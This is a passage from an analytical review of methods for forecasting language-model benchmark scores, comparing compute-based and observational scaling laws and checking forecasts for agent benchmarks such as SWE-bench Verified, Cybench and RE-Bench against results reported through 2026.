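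By 2025 the leading models had scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, so it could no longer test such forecasts. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaced its tasks with harder ones.

### Filling gaps is easier than extrapolating

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, reported much smaller errors on single BIG-Bench tasks. They gathered 56,143 scores from 51 models in six families. Each score was for one model on one of 313 tasks, with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. They trained a small neural network to predict the score from the model family, number of parameters, task and number of examples.

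When Ye and colleagues withheld results at random, the network's RMSE was 5 percentage points. A simple baseline, which added an average effect for each model to an average effect for each task, had an RMSE of 12 points. But a random split leaves results similar to almost every withheld one in the training data. For example, the network might have to predict a model's score on a task with two worked examples when the training data includes that model's scores on the same task with one and three. Ye and colleagues therefore withheld increasingly large blocks of results, and in an appendix they withheld the largest model of a family. R² in the table is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explained.

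| What the researchers withheld | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random results | 5.0 pp | 0.95 |
| All results of a model on a task | 6.2 pp | 0.93 |
| All results of a family on a task | 7.4 pp | 0.89 |
| A third of the tasks for a third of the families | 8.4 pp | 0.86 |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 13.1 pp | 0.70 |
| The largest PaLM model | 27.1 pp | 0.15 |

The last result is close to having no forecast, since giving every task the average of PaLM's actual scores would have produced an RMSE of about 29 pp. The last two rows also differ in whether the network had to extrapolate to a larger model than any it had seen. It did for the largest PaLM, which was the biggest model in the collection, but when GPT-3's largest model was withheld, the data still contained bigger models from other families.

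The increase in compute was similar to the one in Owen's study. Google trained all three sizes of PaLM on the same amount of text, so the largest took about nine times the compute of the next largest. Owen's error of 6 pp over a tenfold increase was a mean absolute error for aggregate scores, while the 27 pp is an RMSE for single tasks, which gives large misses more weight. Because the methods also differed, comparing the two errors does not isolate the effect of aggregation. Still, an excellent result on a random split guarantees little about how accurately a method will predict the next larger model's scores.

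Predictions improved considerably when Ye and colleagues added 10% of the largest PaLM's results to the training data, with the RMSE on the rest falling to 17 percentage points. A developer who has already trained a model could use this method to run fewer tests, but a forecaster has no results to add before the model exists.

Random splits can also make sudden jumps in performance look predictable. The network's R² was 0.94 on tasks that earlier work had classed as emergent, meaning that performance rises abruptly with scale, and 0.95 on the others. One of the most predictable tasks was a form of modified arithmetic known for such a jump. Ye and colleagues suggested that the network's training data had included the jump in results from other models or from prompts with a different number of examples. They acknowledged that their main experiments tested interpolation and that extrapolating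 to larger models remained difficult.

### Why single tasks scatter

Epoch AI's worst misses were concentrated among multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identified a cause in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* For five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely each question's result tracked training compute at each step in converting a model's probabilities into a score.

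On ARC Challenge, the set of school science questions that Meta used for Llama 3, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities of the answer choices to add up to 100% reduced that share to 40%, and marking the most probable answer as right or wrong reduced it further.

Rescaling weakens the correlation with compute so much because larger models often give more probability to the wrong answers as well. Suppose that the right answer's probability, among all the text a model could produce, rises from 2% to 4%, while the three wrong answers together rise from 4% to 12%. The model has become twice as likely to give the right answer, but that answer's share among the four options has fallen from 33% to 25%. The Brier score gives partial credit, but it did not restore the correlation because it also depends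 on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out when a benchmark averages over its questions. A shift of probability between two wrong answers changes the score only if one of them is about as probable as the right answer, so there is no matching shift in the other direction. This can be consistent with Owen's finding that aggregates are easier to predict, because Owen's aggregates combined many different tasks, and averaging can reduce the scatter between tasks without removing an error that their questions share. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer on each question separately. They did not show that this works, and the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one. Their largest models had only 13 billion parameters,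 so the percentages may differ for frontier models.

Multiple-choice scoring is only part of why benchmark scores are hard to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They plotted scores against a model's loss on general text instead of compute. After a simple transformation of the loss, the relationship was close to a straight line for 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

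Lourie and colleagues arrived at the 39% by classifying the shapes of complete curves. They did not withhold the larger models, so the figure does not measure how often forecasts succeed. It may also understate how well Owen's method works, because they counted sudden rises as irregular, and a sigmoid fits those better than a straight line does if the data extend to the rise. Neither shape would fit the tasks that changed direction. The 46 tasks all came from one project, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may make scaling more regular.

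Whether scores follow a regular trend may also depend on details of the test. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and highlighted three on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models' losses covered too narrow a range, but a trend was visible across the other group's wider range. An analyst who had only the first group's results could have concluded that better models don't score higher on BoolQ.

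## Predicting new models from their scores on other benchmarks

The comparison of Llama 3.1 with DeepSeek-V3 showed that training compute is an unreliable common scale for models from different developers. Ruan and colleagues replaced it with a measure of general ability extracted from models' scores on standard benchmarks. They call the resulting formulas observational scaling laws, because researchers can fit them to existing models without training new ones.

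### From a table of scores to a forecast

The analysis started with the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A family is a set of models that one developer trained at different sizes with much the same recipe, such as the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC Challenge, HumanEval, GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and XWinograd (working out what pronouns refer to in several languages).

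Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so the eight columns overlap heavily. Principal component analysis condenses such a table. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component, or PC-1. The next component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. PC-1 explained nearly 80% of the variation in this table, and the first three components together explained about 97%. Apart from a constant:

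PC-1 = 0.55 GSM8K + 0.45 MMLU + 0.38 HellaSwag + 0.35 HumanEval + 0.34 ARC + 0.24 Winogrande + 0.21 XWinograd + 0.08 TruthfulQA

Every benchmark has a positive weight in PC-1, so Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability. They interpret PC-2 as reasoning. HumanEval has by far the largest weight in PC-3, which they interpret as programming. A different selection of models or benchmarks would produce different components.

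The method has three equations. B stands for a model's benchmark scores, S for its three components, C for its training compute, f for its family and p for its score on the task to be predicted:

S = γB

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

p = (1 − h) + h / (1 + exp(−(β·S + α)))

The weights γ turn scores into components. The parameters θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently a family turns compute into ability. The last equation is a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% and a floor of 1 − h, which was zero in most of the fits. Its parameters are the same for all families.

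Within each of the 12 families that Ruan and colleagues plotted, the logarithm of compute explained at least 94% of the variation in PC-1, although some families had only three or four models. The slopes differed widely between families. Multiplying compute by ten raised PC-1 by 0.52 in the Llama-2 family but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta.

A forecast uses only the first and last equations, which combine into a single formula. For multiplying two-digit numbers, with each score written as a number between 0 and 1, Ruan and colleagues published:

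logit(p) = 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval + 1.95 ARC + 1.62 MMLU + 0.55 HellaSwag + 0.14 TruthfulQA − 0.63 Winogrande − 8.00

GSM8K was left out because it already tests arithmetic. Llama-2 70B's seven scores, including 82% on XWinograd and 30% on HumanEval, give a logit of 2.01 and a predicted score of 88%.

The weights describe correlations among the fitted models, which may not be causal. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd has a weight of 34. If a model's XWinograd score is one percentage point higher and its other scores are unchanged, its predicted odds of subtracting correctly rise by 41%. A small error in measuring one benchmark can therefore change the forecast substantially.

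### Errors on the larger models

The main backtest was the holdout by scale described earlier, which fitted on 47 smaller models and tested on 30 larger ones. For comparison, Ruan and colleagues fitted sigmoids to training compute alone and to the number of parameters alone.

Four of the target tasks were BIG-Bench tasks that earlier researchers had classed as emergent. The other targets were GSM8K scores with three prompting methods: direct answers, chain-of-thought, and self-consistency, which takes the most common of five reasoned answers. The table shows RMSE in percentage points, converted from the published mean squared errors. The two arithmetic tasks used the lower cutoff mentioned earlier.

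| Task | Compute alone | PC-1 alone | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11.4 | 15.8 | 5.1 |
| Questions in Persian | 9.7 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27.4 | 60.0 | 13.0 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33.2 | 25.5 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K, direct answers | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought | 19.2 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 19.5 | 15.5 | 7.5 |

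Forecasts from three components had less than half the error of forecasts from compute on every task. On the Persian questions, the fitted curve gives about 2% for a model as capable as Llama-2 7B, and it reaches 50% only at the ability of a Llama-2 model trained with about 50 times as much compute as the 7B model. The small models' scores were therefore some evidence of a rise that had barely begun. However, the curve predicts only 16% for a model as capable as Llama-2 70B, and errors in percentage points tend to be small when scores are low.

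PC-1 alone was less reliable, since a general capability score can rank models well but still predict their scores on a particular skill poorly. It predicted scores less accurately than compute did on unscrambling words and much less accurately on subtraction, where its forecasts were typically off by 60 points, which made them useless.

Adding a fourth component also raised the error on GSM8K with chain-of-thought, from 6.9 to 16.7 points. Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because three worked best in most of their experiments, so the scores of the withheld models influenced the method. The errors in the last column are therefore probably somewhat lower than the true forecast error.

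The worst fit was on a task that involves transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet. Predictions from the three components were off by 31 points, slightly more than those from a curve based only on the number of parameters. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their eight benchmarks did not cover the skills this task requires. Predictions could fail for the same reason on a dangerous skill that has little in common with standard tests.

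Compute alone occasionally predicted scores better than the components did. On BIG-Bench Hard with chain-of-thought prompts, its predictions were off by 5.7 points, compared with 9.8 for the components. Ruan and colleagues attribute compute's good performance there to averaging over many tasks, which fits Owen's finding that compute predicts aggregate scores better than scores on individual tasks. On three-digit subtraction with the original, higher cutoff, compute was off by 5 points and the components by 18.

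The choice of cutoff mattered on other tasks too. Ruan and colleagues repeated the tests, withholding from 60% to 5% of the models. Predictions from the three components usually had lower overall error than predictions from compute, but on the Persian questions their error across the range of compute cutoffs was about twice as large.

### Forecasting agents

Ruan and colleagues ran two further tests on AgentBench and AgentBoard, collections of tasks in which a model must take a series of actions. They used models that developers had trained to follow instructions, including closed ones. They withheld the top 10% of models on each benchmark, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. They could not use a compute baseline because the developers had not disclosed their training compute.

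The predictions were typically off by 1.5 percentage points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. HumanEval had the largest weight in both formulas, which suggests that programming ability was the best predictor of performance as an agent.

These results are weak evidence because they rest on so few withheld models. When Ruan and colleagues withheld 20% of the models on AgentBench, the error rose to 7.6 points and the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction for anyone using them to judge risk. The researchers also chose which models to withhold by performance rather than release date, and several models in the fit came out after GPT-4. They could not run all the standard tests on closed models in the same way, so they took most of those models' scores from reports by the developers, who may have used more favourable prompts.

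### The preregistered test

The preregistered test is stronger evidence because the holdout had influenced some choices. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues promised to test their published formulas on later models. Four months later, they did so on 20 new models from eight families, including Qwen2 72B, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.1 405B had about 450 times the compute of the largest models in the standard fit.

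They entered each new model's standard benchmark scores into the formulas and compared the predictions with the model's actual scores on the target tasks. The table shows the RMSE in percentage points.

| Task | Compute alone | Three components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Questions in Persian | 14.5 | 5.7 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25.1 | 11.4 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 34.6 | 9.9 |
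| GSM8K, direct answers | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought | 21.2 | 7.7 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 21.4 | 8.0 |

The components again predicted scores more accurately than compute did on every task, and the errors stayed close to those on the holdout. The error grew most clearly on GSM8K with direct answers, where it nearly doubled from 2.7 points. Ruan and colleagues call this prediction "a bit off" but consistent with the general trend.

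These figures may understate the forecasts' errors on new models. The paper does not state whether they cover only the 20 new models or also the 30 holdout models. If all 50 counted equally, the typical error on the new models was between 7 and 9 points on the five tasks with the standard cutoff. That would still be well below the compute forecasts' errors on most of these tasks.

The preregistration also had two small weaknesses. Ruan and colleagues fixed a minor issue in July 2024 that slightly changed their numerical results, according to the paper's changelog. The formulas they scored in September may therefore differ a little from the May versions, and some test models, such as Qwen2, were already out by July. DeepSeek had also released another test model, DeepSeek-V2, shortly before the forecasts appeared. Neither weakness is likely to explain the good results, since the formulas were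 still fitted to models at or below the cutoff.

A larger gap is that Ruan and colleagues reported no results for the new models on AgentBench or AgentBoard, two agent benchmarks for which they had also published formulas. The forecasts most relevant to safety have therefore been tested only on the small holdout.

In September they also applied the method to three harder benchmarks from a revised public leaderboard. Predictions from the components were off by 2.9 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 4.7 on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark and 3.9 on BIG-Bench Hard. Predictions from compute were off by 4.8, 11.4 and 16.4 points, respectively. The researchers had not preregistered these formulas. They had excluded two benchmarks on which existing models scored too low and one that was too easy to predict from the others.

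### What the forecaster must already know

The September test checked whether the formulas still worked for new models, but did not require anyone to predict how capable those models would be. Each prediction for Llama 3.1 405B started from its scores on MMLU, HumanEval and the other standard tests, which nobody outside Meta could have entered in May 2024. The formulas could predict how a model with given standard scores would do on another task, but not when such a model would arrive.

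The comparison with compute is also uneven, because a developer knows the planned compute before training begins, but benchmark scores exist only afterwards. Predictions from the components had lower error, but their problem was easier because they used much more recent information about each model, including the effects of better data and methods, which compute does not measure.

To forecast next year's model, a forecaster must first predict its principal component scores. The middle equation predicts them from compute, but it requires the model family's slope and intercept, which can't be estimated for a new family until its developer has trained several models. Ruan and colleagues found that forecasts from a single family usually needed at least five models, and even then worked on one task and failed on another. A forecaster can instead extrapolate PC-1, or a similar score such as Epoch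 AI's capability index, by release date. Both methods add error beyond that shown in the tables above.

Ruan and colleagues wanted to help researchers who cannot afford to train models at many sizes but need to know whether a finding will hold for stronger ones. Forecasting capabilities for particular dates was not their main aim. Someone who invents a prompting technique, for example, can test it on weak public models, fit a curve and see whether the gain should grow or disappear. The method also allows comparisons with closed models whose compute is secret.

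This kind of prediction can work with few models, though less accurately. Ruan and colleagues used a statistical criterion to choose 12 representative models for the fit. The error on GSM8K with chain-of-thought rose from 6.9 to 11 points, compared with 23 points when the 12 models were chosen at random.

A safety team could use the same approach as an early warning. Standard benchmarks are quick to run, while a careful test of dangerous abilities may take weeks, so the team could use the forecasts to decide which new models to test first. The forecasts could not replace the careful test, because they depend on standard scores reflecting real ability. If benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data, its standard scores would be too high, and the forecast probably would be too. If the standard tests missed a relevant skill, the forecast could be too low.

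### Predicting a larger model from a smaller sibling

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) point out that Ruan and colleagues' approach assumes the target model has already been trained. In *Sloth*, they try to avoid needing the target model's own scores by predicting a large model's performance from a small model in the same family.

Sloth also reduces benchmark scores to a few underlying skills, but it models each skill directly from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

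θ_k = a_fk + b_1k log N + b_2k log D + b_3k log N log D

Here θ_k is the level of skill k. The intercept a_fk differs by family and accounts for everything particular to that family, such as the quality of its data. All families share the other coefficients, so one small model is enough to estimate a new family's intercepts. The formula then gives the skills of a larger model in that family. Each benchmark score is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills.

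Sharing coefficients lowers the number of free parameters, which should reduce the risk of fitting noise. With three skills, 12 benchmarks and 30 families, Sloth's basic version has 159 parameters, while a compute-based sigmoid with a separate intercept for each family and benchmark has 396.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 model families. For each family, they included only the smallest model in the fit and predicted the scores of the rest. When they tested a family's basic version, they also removed its instruction-tuned version from the fit, and vice versa, to prevent leakage between the two. Sloth's mean absolute error was often lower than that of the alternatives, which included a compute-only sigmoid and a version of Ruan and colleagues' method that predicts the components from compute. In another test, they withheld Llama 3 70B and predicted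 its HumanEval score with what they call "decent accuracy".

This comes closer to a real forecast but does not predict next year's model. The fit could include families released after the one being tested, so the test did not hold out models by release date. The method also needs at least one model from the family, which the researchers consider its main limitation. A developer's lead time is the interval between training the small model and the large one, but outsiders can have none, as when Meta released the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on the same day.

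A new generation also brings new training methods, and these can matter more than size. Maia Polo and colleagues found that instruction tuning affected models' ability to follow instructions far more than the number of parameters or training tokens did. Sloth can account for this effect only after someone has measured it in a smaller model from the same family.

### Intervals

Neither project allows a proper check of calibration. Ruan and colleagues drew 95% confidence intervals for four tasks in the holdout by scale and reported that the observed scores fell inside them. It would be surprising for every score to do so if the intervals reflected only uncertainty about the curve, so it is unclear what the 95% refers to. The four tasks also did not include the phonetic alphabet task, where the forecast failed badly.

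The preregistered formulas had no prediction intervals, so the 20 new models show how large the errors were, but not whether the researchers would have expected errors that large. The main text of *Sloth* gives no prediction intervals either. Its method estimates a single central value for each score, so a user would have to derive a range from past errors, which come mostly from model families similar to those used in the fit.

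## Forecasts of agent benchmarks for January 2026

The formulas that Ruan and colleagues published require a new model's standard benchmark scores, so they cannot predict how next year's best model will perform. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) based their forecasts on dates instead. In February 2025, they forecast how well the best AI agents would score on three benchmarks in January 2026. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and work through many steps by itself. They also gave 95% intervals for the dates on which agents would reach certain levels. Readers can check the method against both the older models in its backtest and the models that came out after the forecast.

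### Six routes to a score

Each of the six routes starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two predict the benchmark score directly with a sigmoid. The other four first use a straight line to predict a measure of general capability, then a sigmoid to turn that measure into a score. The capability measure is either PC-1, which Ruan and colleagues extracted from a table of benchmark scores, or an Elo rating.

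Elo ratings come from chess. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows its users two models' answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. It then rates the models on the results of these contests. The difference between two ratings gives the probability that users will prefer model A to model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead should win 91% of the time. In the data that Pimpale and colleagues used, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 has a rating of 1335 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo has 1106, so users should prefer o1 about 79% of the time.

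Elo ratings are public for almost all frontier models, including those whose developers keep training compute secret. They also have no ceiling, while PC-1 stops rising once models have solved the benchmarks behind it. However, a rating only measures a model relative to the others in the pool. A forecast of 1,400 for January 2026 therefore means a model that would earn 1,400 against the models of early 2025, even if its rating on the site is different.

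Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict the best performance at a given time, so they fitted the straight line only to frontier models. A model counted as frontier if no model with an earlier date (or less compute) had done better. For the sigmoid, they assumed that strong and weak models follow the same relationship between capability and score, which let them use data from all models.

Seven models in the paper's table of agent results, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, were on the Elo frontier when they were released. A straight line through their Elo ratings rises by about 77 points a year and reaches roughly 1,400 in January 2026. Each benchmark's sigmoid then converts that rating into a score.

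### A backtest over a few months

The backtest used the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. It covered 38 models with Elo ratings and six benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest MATH problems, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), IFEval (following precise instructions) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning).

Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. Using an expanding window, they fitted each route to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and finally fitted it to the first three and tested it on the fourth. The table shows the RMSE on frontier models in percentage points.

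| Route | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The route from release date through PC-1 had the lowest error, followed by the route from release date through Elo. Adding a capability measure helped in three of the four cases. The exception was the route from compute through Elo, which had more than twice the error of the best route.

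In a second test, Pimpale and colleagues gave the sigmoid each new model's actual capability measure and predicted the scores of all models, not just those on the frontier. They left the target benchmark out of PC-1 and computed the component only from models already released. PC-1 had an RMSE of 6.8 pp and Elo 8.0 pp, compared with 10.2 pp for compute and 14.6 pp for release date. Since Elo predicted scores fairly well once it was known, the line from compute to Elo was probably the least accurate step in the worst route. Each window had few frontier models, though, and one badly placed line could account for much of the error.

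Release date was the worst predictor in this second test because developers often release small and large models together, and a date cannot distinguish them. For example, Meta released the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 together, but they scored 38% and 53% on MMLU-Pro. Release date is useful only for forecasting the best score available at a given date.

The main weakness of the backtest is its short lead time. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some test windows covered only two months, so they had little evidence about longer periods. All 38 models were released within about 18 months of each other, and based on the release dates in the paper, no test window was longer than about five months. The forecasts for January 2026 extended about 13 months beyond the newest model in the data.

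The paper gives no naive baseline, but a rough one can be calculated from its table of scores by assuming at the start of each window that the best score so far will not change. On the frontier models by release date, this baseline's RMSE would have been about 3 pp in the first and last windows and about 13 pp in the middle one, when Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B were released. Its overall RMSE is between 6 and 10 pp, depending on how the windows are averaged, and the best route's 8.2 pp falls inside that range. The backtest therefore shows which routes did better than others, but not that any of them beat a forecast of no change over a few months.

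The backtest also provides little evidence about agents. The six benchmarks consist mostly of questions with short answers, and the strongest models of the period, such as GPT-4 and Claude, were not on the leaderboard. Applying the method to agents built on closed models required a further assumption that the backtest had not tested.

### The forecasts for agents

Pimpale and colleagues used the method that goes from release date through Elo for the live forecasts, although it had come second, because training compute was secret for most frontier models and many of them lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1.

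One of the three targets was SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems. Another was Cybench, which has 40 tasks from four professional hacking contests. In each task, the agent must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours, depending on the task. The third target, METR's RE-Bench, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a program run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 matches an expert's reference solution, though agents can score above 1.

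The researchers made two kinds of forecast because agents' scores depend heavily on elicitation. For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with a simple agent of their own. It had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and it could use at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards, where agents often had prompts written for the benchmark or made several attempts at a problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

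The RE-Bench forecast used METR's scores for eight models. It covered only low elicitation, since METR had not put much effort into elicitation. The sigmoid fitted to these scores had a ceiling of 1.67, based on estimates of the best achievable result on each task. The ceiling for the other two benchmarks was 100%.

Elo was a loose guide to how well these models worked as agents. GPT-4o mini was rated 1274 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1284, so Claude should win only about 51 of 100 comparisons between them. With the same simple agent, GPT-4o mini solved 8% of SWE-bench Verified and Claude solved 33%. Users who compare chat answers reward qualities such as clear writing, which do not help a model fix a program. A sigmoid fitted to such data can estimate the average score of models at a given rating, but the best agent may score far above that average.

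### What the best agents scored

Epoch AI collected the best published results at the end of 2025 to score a survey of forecasters, and the same results can also be used to test the forecasts for January 2026. In the table, the error is the forecast minus the result, so a negative error means the forecast was too low.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result, end of 2025 | 80.9% | 82% | 1.13 |
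| High-elicitation forecast | 87% | 66% | None |
| Error | +6.1 pp | −16 pp | |
| Low-elicitation forecast | 54% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Error | −26.9 pp | −27 pp | −0.40 |

The high-elicitation errors are fairer to use for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, because Epoch AI looked for the best published scores. A proper test of the low-elicitation forecasts would require running the original simple agent with the newer models. The 82% on Cybench also came from a fairly simple set-up, in which Anthropic gave its model a code editor, a terminal and standard security tools. The low forecast of 55% was therefore probably well below what a simple agent could do by then, although Anthropic may have allowed much more computation per task.

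Every forecast except the low-elicitation one for SWE-bench Verified was closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change would have been. The best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2024 was about 62%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 19 pp. That 62% excludes the 71.7% OpenAI announced for its o3 model in December 2024, which Binksmith and colleagues did not count because o3 had five attempts at each problem. With o3 included, a forecast of no change would have missed by 9 pp, not much more than the high-elicitation forecast's 6 pp.

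The survey's organisers put the best Cybench score at the end of 2024 at 35%. From that baseline, the forecast predicted a rise of 31 percentage points, about two thirds of the actual 47. The best RE-Bench score in METR's data was 0.51, and the forecast predicted about a third of the rise to 1.13. The method underestimated progress most on RE-Bench, which had the fewest models in the fit.

#### SWE-bench Verified

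Claude Opus 4.5 set the SWE-bench Verified record of 80.9%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. Faulty tasks cannot explain why scores stopped at 81%, because a later model scored much higher. They may still have slowed progress near the top, and the sigmoid did not account for them because its ceiling was 100%.

Whether the forecast was too high or too low also depended on the month. The forecast curve rose smoothly from 87% in January 2026 to 90% in March. The record stayed at about 81% until April, when Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecast was therefore 6 pp too high in January but a few points too low in April. Records jump with individual releases, so the error on a single date partly depends on when developers happened to publish.

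#### Cybench

The Cybench forecast still looked about right in September 2025, when Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 60%, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% two months later.

Anthropic has published three different Cybench scores for Claude Opus 4.5. The system card released with the model in November 2025 gives an average single-attempt success rate of 82% on 39 of the 40 tasks. If the model had always failed the missing task, it would still have scored 80% on the full set. Another score, 79%, appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, in a comparison that left out three tasks.

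In April 2026, Anthropic reported finding grading errors that had marked some successful answers as wrong. The corrected chart covers 35 tasks and shows Claude Opus 4.5 at 89%, according to an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, *Section 3*. The forecast of 66% was 13, 16 or 23 pp too low, depending on which version of the score is used. That 10 pp range is larger than the entire SWE-bench error.

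The label "high elicitation" was also misleading for Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues noted that their two Cybench forecasts were close together, probably because few people had tried hard to improve agents on it. A curve fitted to scores achieved with little effort will be too low if developers later start to care about the benchmark. The data were also thin, and the paper's table lacks the 45% score that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had measured for o1. The survey's organisers did not know of that result either when they listed 35% as the record.

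#### RE-Bench

Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 on RE-Bench, but on only five of the seven tasks. If it had made no progress on the other two and scored 0 on each, its seven-task average would still have been 0.81, above the forecast of 0.73. The missing tasks could change the size of the gap, but they are unlikely to bring the score below the forecast. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

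Part of the gap may come from elicitation. In METR's data, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.51, but it reached 0.61 when it made 128 separate half-hour attempts at each task and the testers kept the best one. A forecast fitted to scores like the first would look too low against a result like the second, even if it had predicted the model's ability correctly. However, the difference of 0.10 is only a quarter of the error.

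The assumed ceiling of 1.67 probably mattered less. Averaging the task maximums listed for the survey gives 1.82, but all the scores in the fit were far below either value, so the higher ceiling would have changed the forecast very little.

### The forecast dates and their intervals

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, 90% on Cybench, and a score of 1 on RE-Bench. The first two forecasts in the table assume high elicitation.

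| Level | Central estimate | 95% interval | First reported | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 | Yes |
| Cybench, 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February 2026 | No, two months too early |
| RE-Bench, 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | November 2025 | Yes |

The SWE-bench forecast was accurate to within about a month. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April 2026, about a month after the central estimate. A table copied from it into the Hacker News discussion opened by be7a (2026), *System Card*, gives the model 93.9%, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic limited access to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability, so the best publicly available model was still about 9 pp short of the threshold. The restricted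 model counts because Pimpale and colleagues defined frontier performance as that of the best model known.

On Cybench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% in February 2026, two months before the forecast interval began and ten months before the central estimate. The corrected grading does not change the month in which a model first reached the threshold, because it raises Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% but leaves Claude Opus 4.5 at 89%, just short of the threshold.

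The omitted tasks leave some doubt about this miss. Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 tasks for the February result, citing infrastructure and lack of time. If Claude Opus 4.6 had failed the other three every time, its score on the full set would have been 86%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on 35 tasks, but even that guarantees only 87.5% on the full 40. The models would much more likely have solved at least some of the missing tasks, but a strict test would have required a forecaster to say in advance whether a partial run counts.

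The RE-Bench date is based on Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025, shortly before Claude Opus 4.5, according to the news brief *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5*. That is 13 months before the central estimate and three months after the interval began. Gemini 3 Pro did not attempt two of the seven tasks and would have needed about 0.68 on each to average 1 overall, which is plausible given its other results. An earlier model may also have passed 1 without anyone publishing the score, and the forecast would fail if one had reached 1 before August 2025. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had already beaten the median human expert across five of the tasks when it had a total of 32 hours.

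Two of the three outcomes therefore fell inside their intervals. The one miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, because three independent, perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would include at least one miss about 14% of the time. The three forecasts are also not independent, because they all use the same line from date to Elo. If Elo rises faster than the line predicts, all three dates will tend to come early.

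The successful forecasts are not strong evidence of good calibration either. The RE-Bench interval is almost eight years wide, so the actual date was likely to fall inside it. An interval that wide was little use to a safety team deciding whether to prepare for expert-level research agents in 2025 or in 2032.

### What the intervals left out

Pimpale and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They drew models at random from the data set, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then refit the curves to this sample and recorded the date on which the curves reached the threshold. They repeated this 10,000 times, and each interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting dates.

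This procedure shows how much the forecast depends on which models were sampled. It does not test whether the trend is linear or allow for a new training method that none of those models used, so the result is closer to a confidence interval for the trend than to a prediction interval for the next record.

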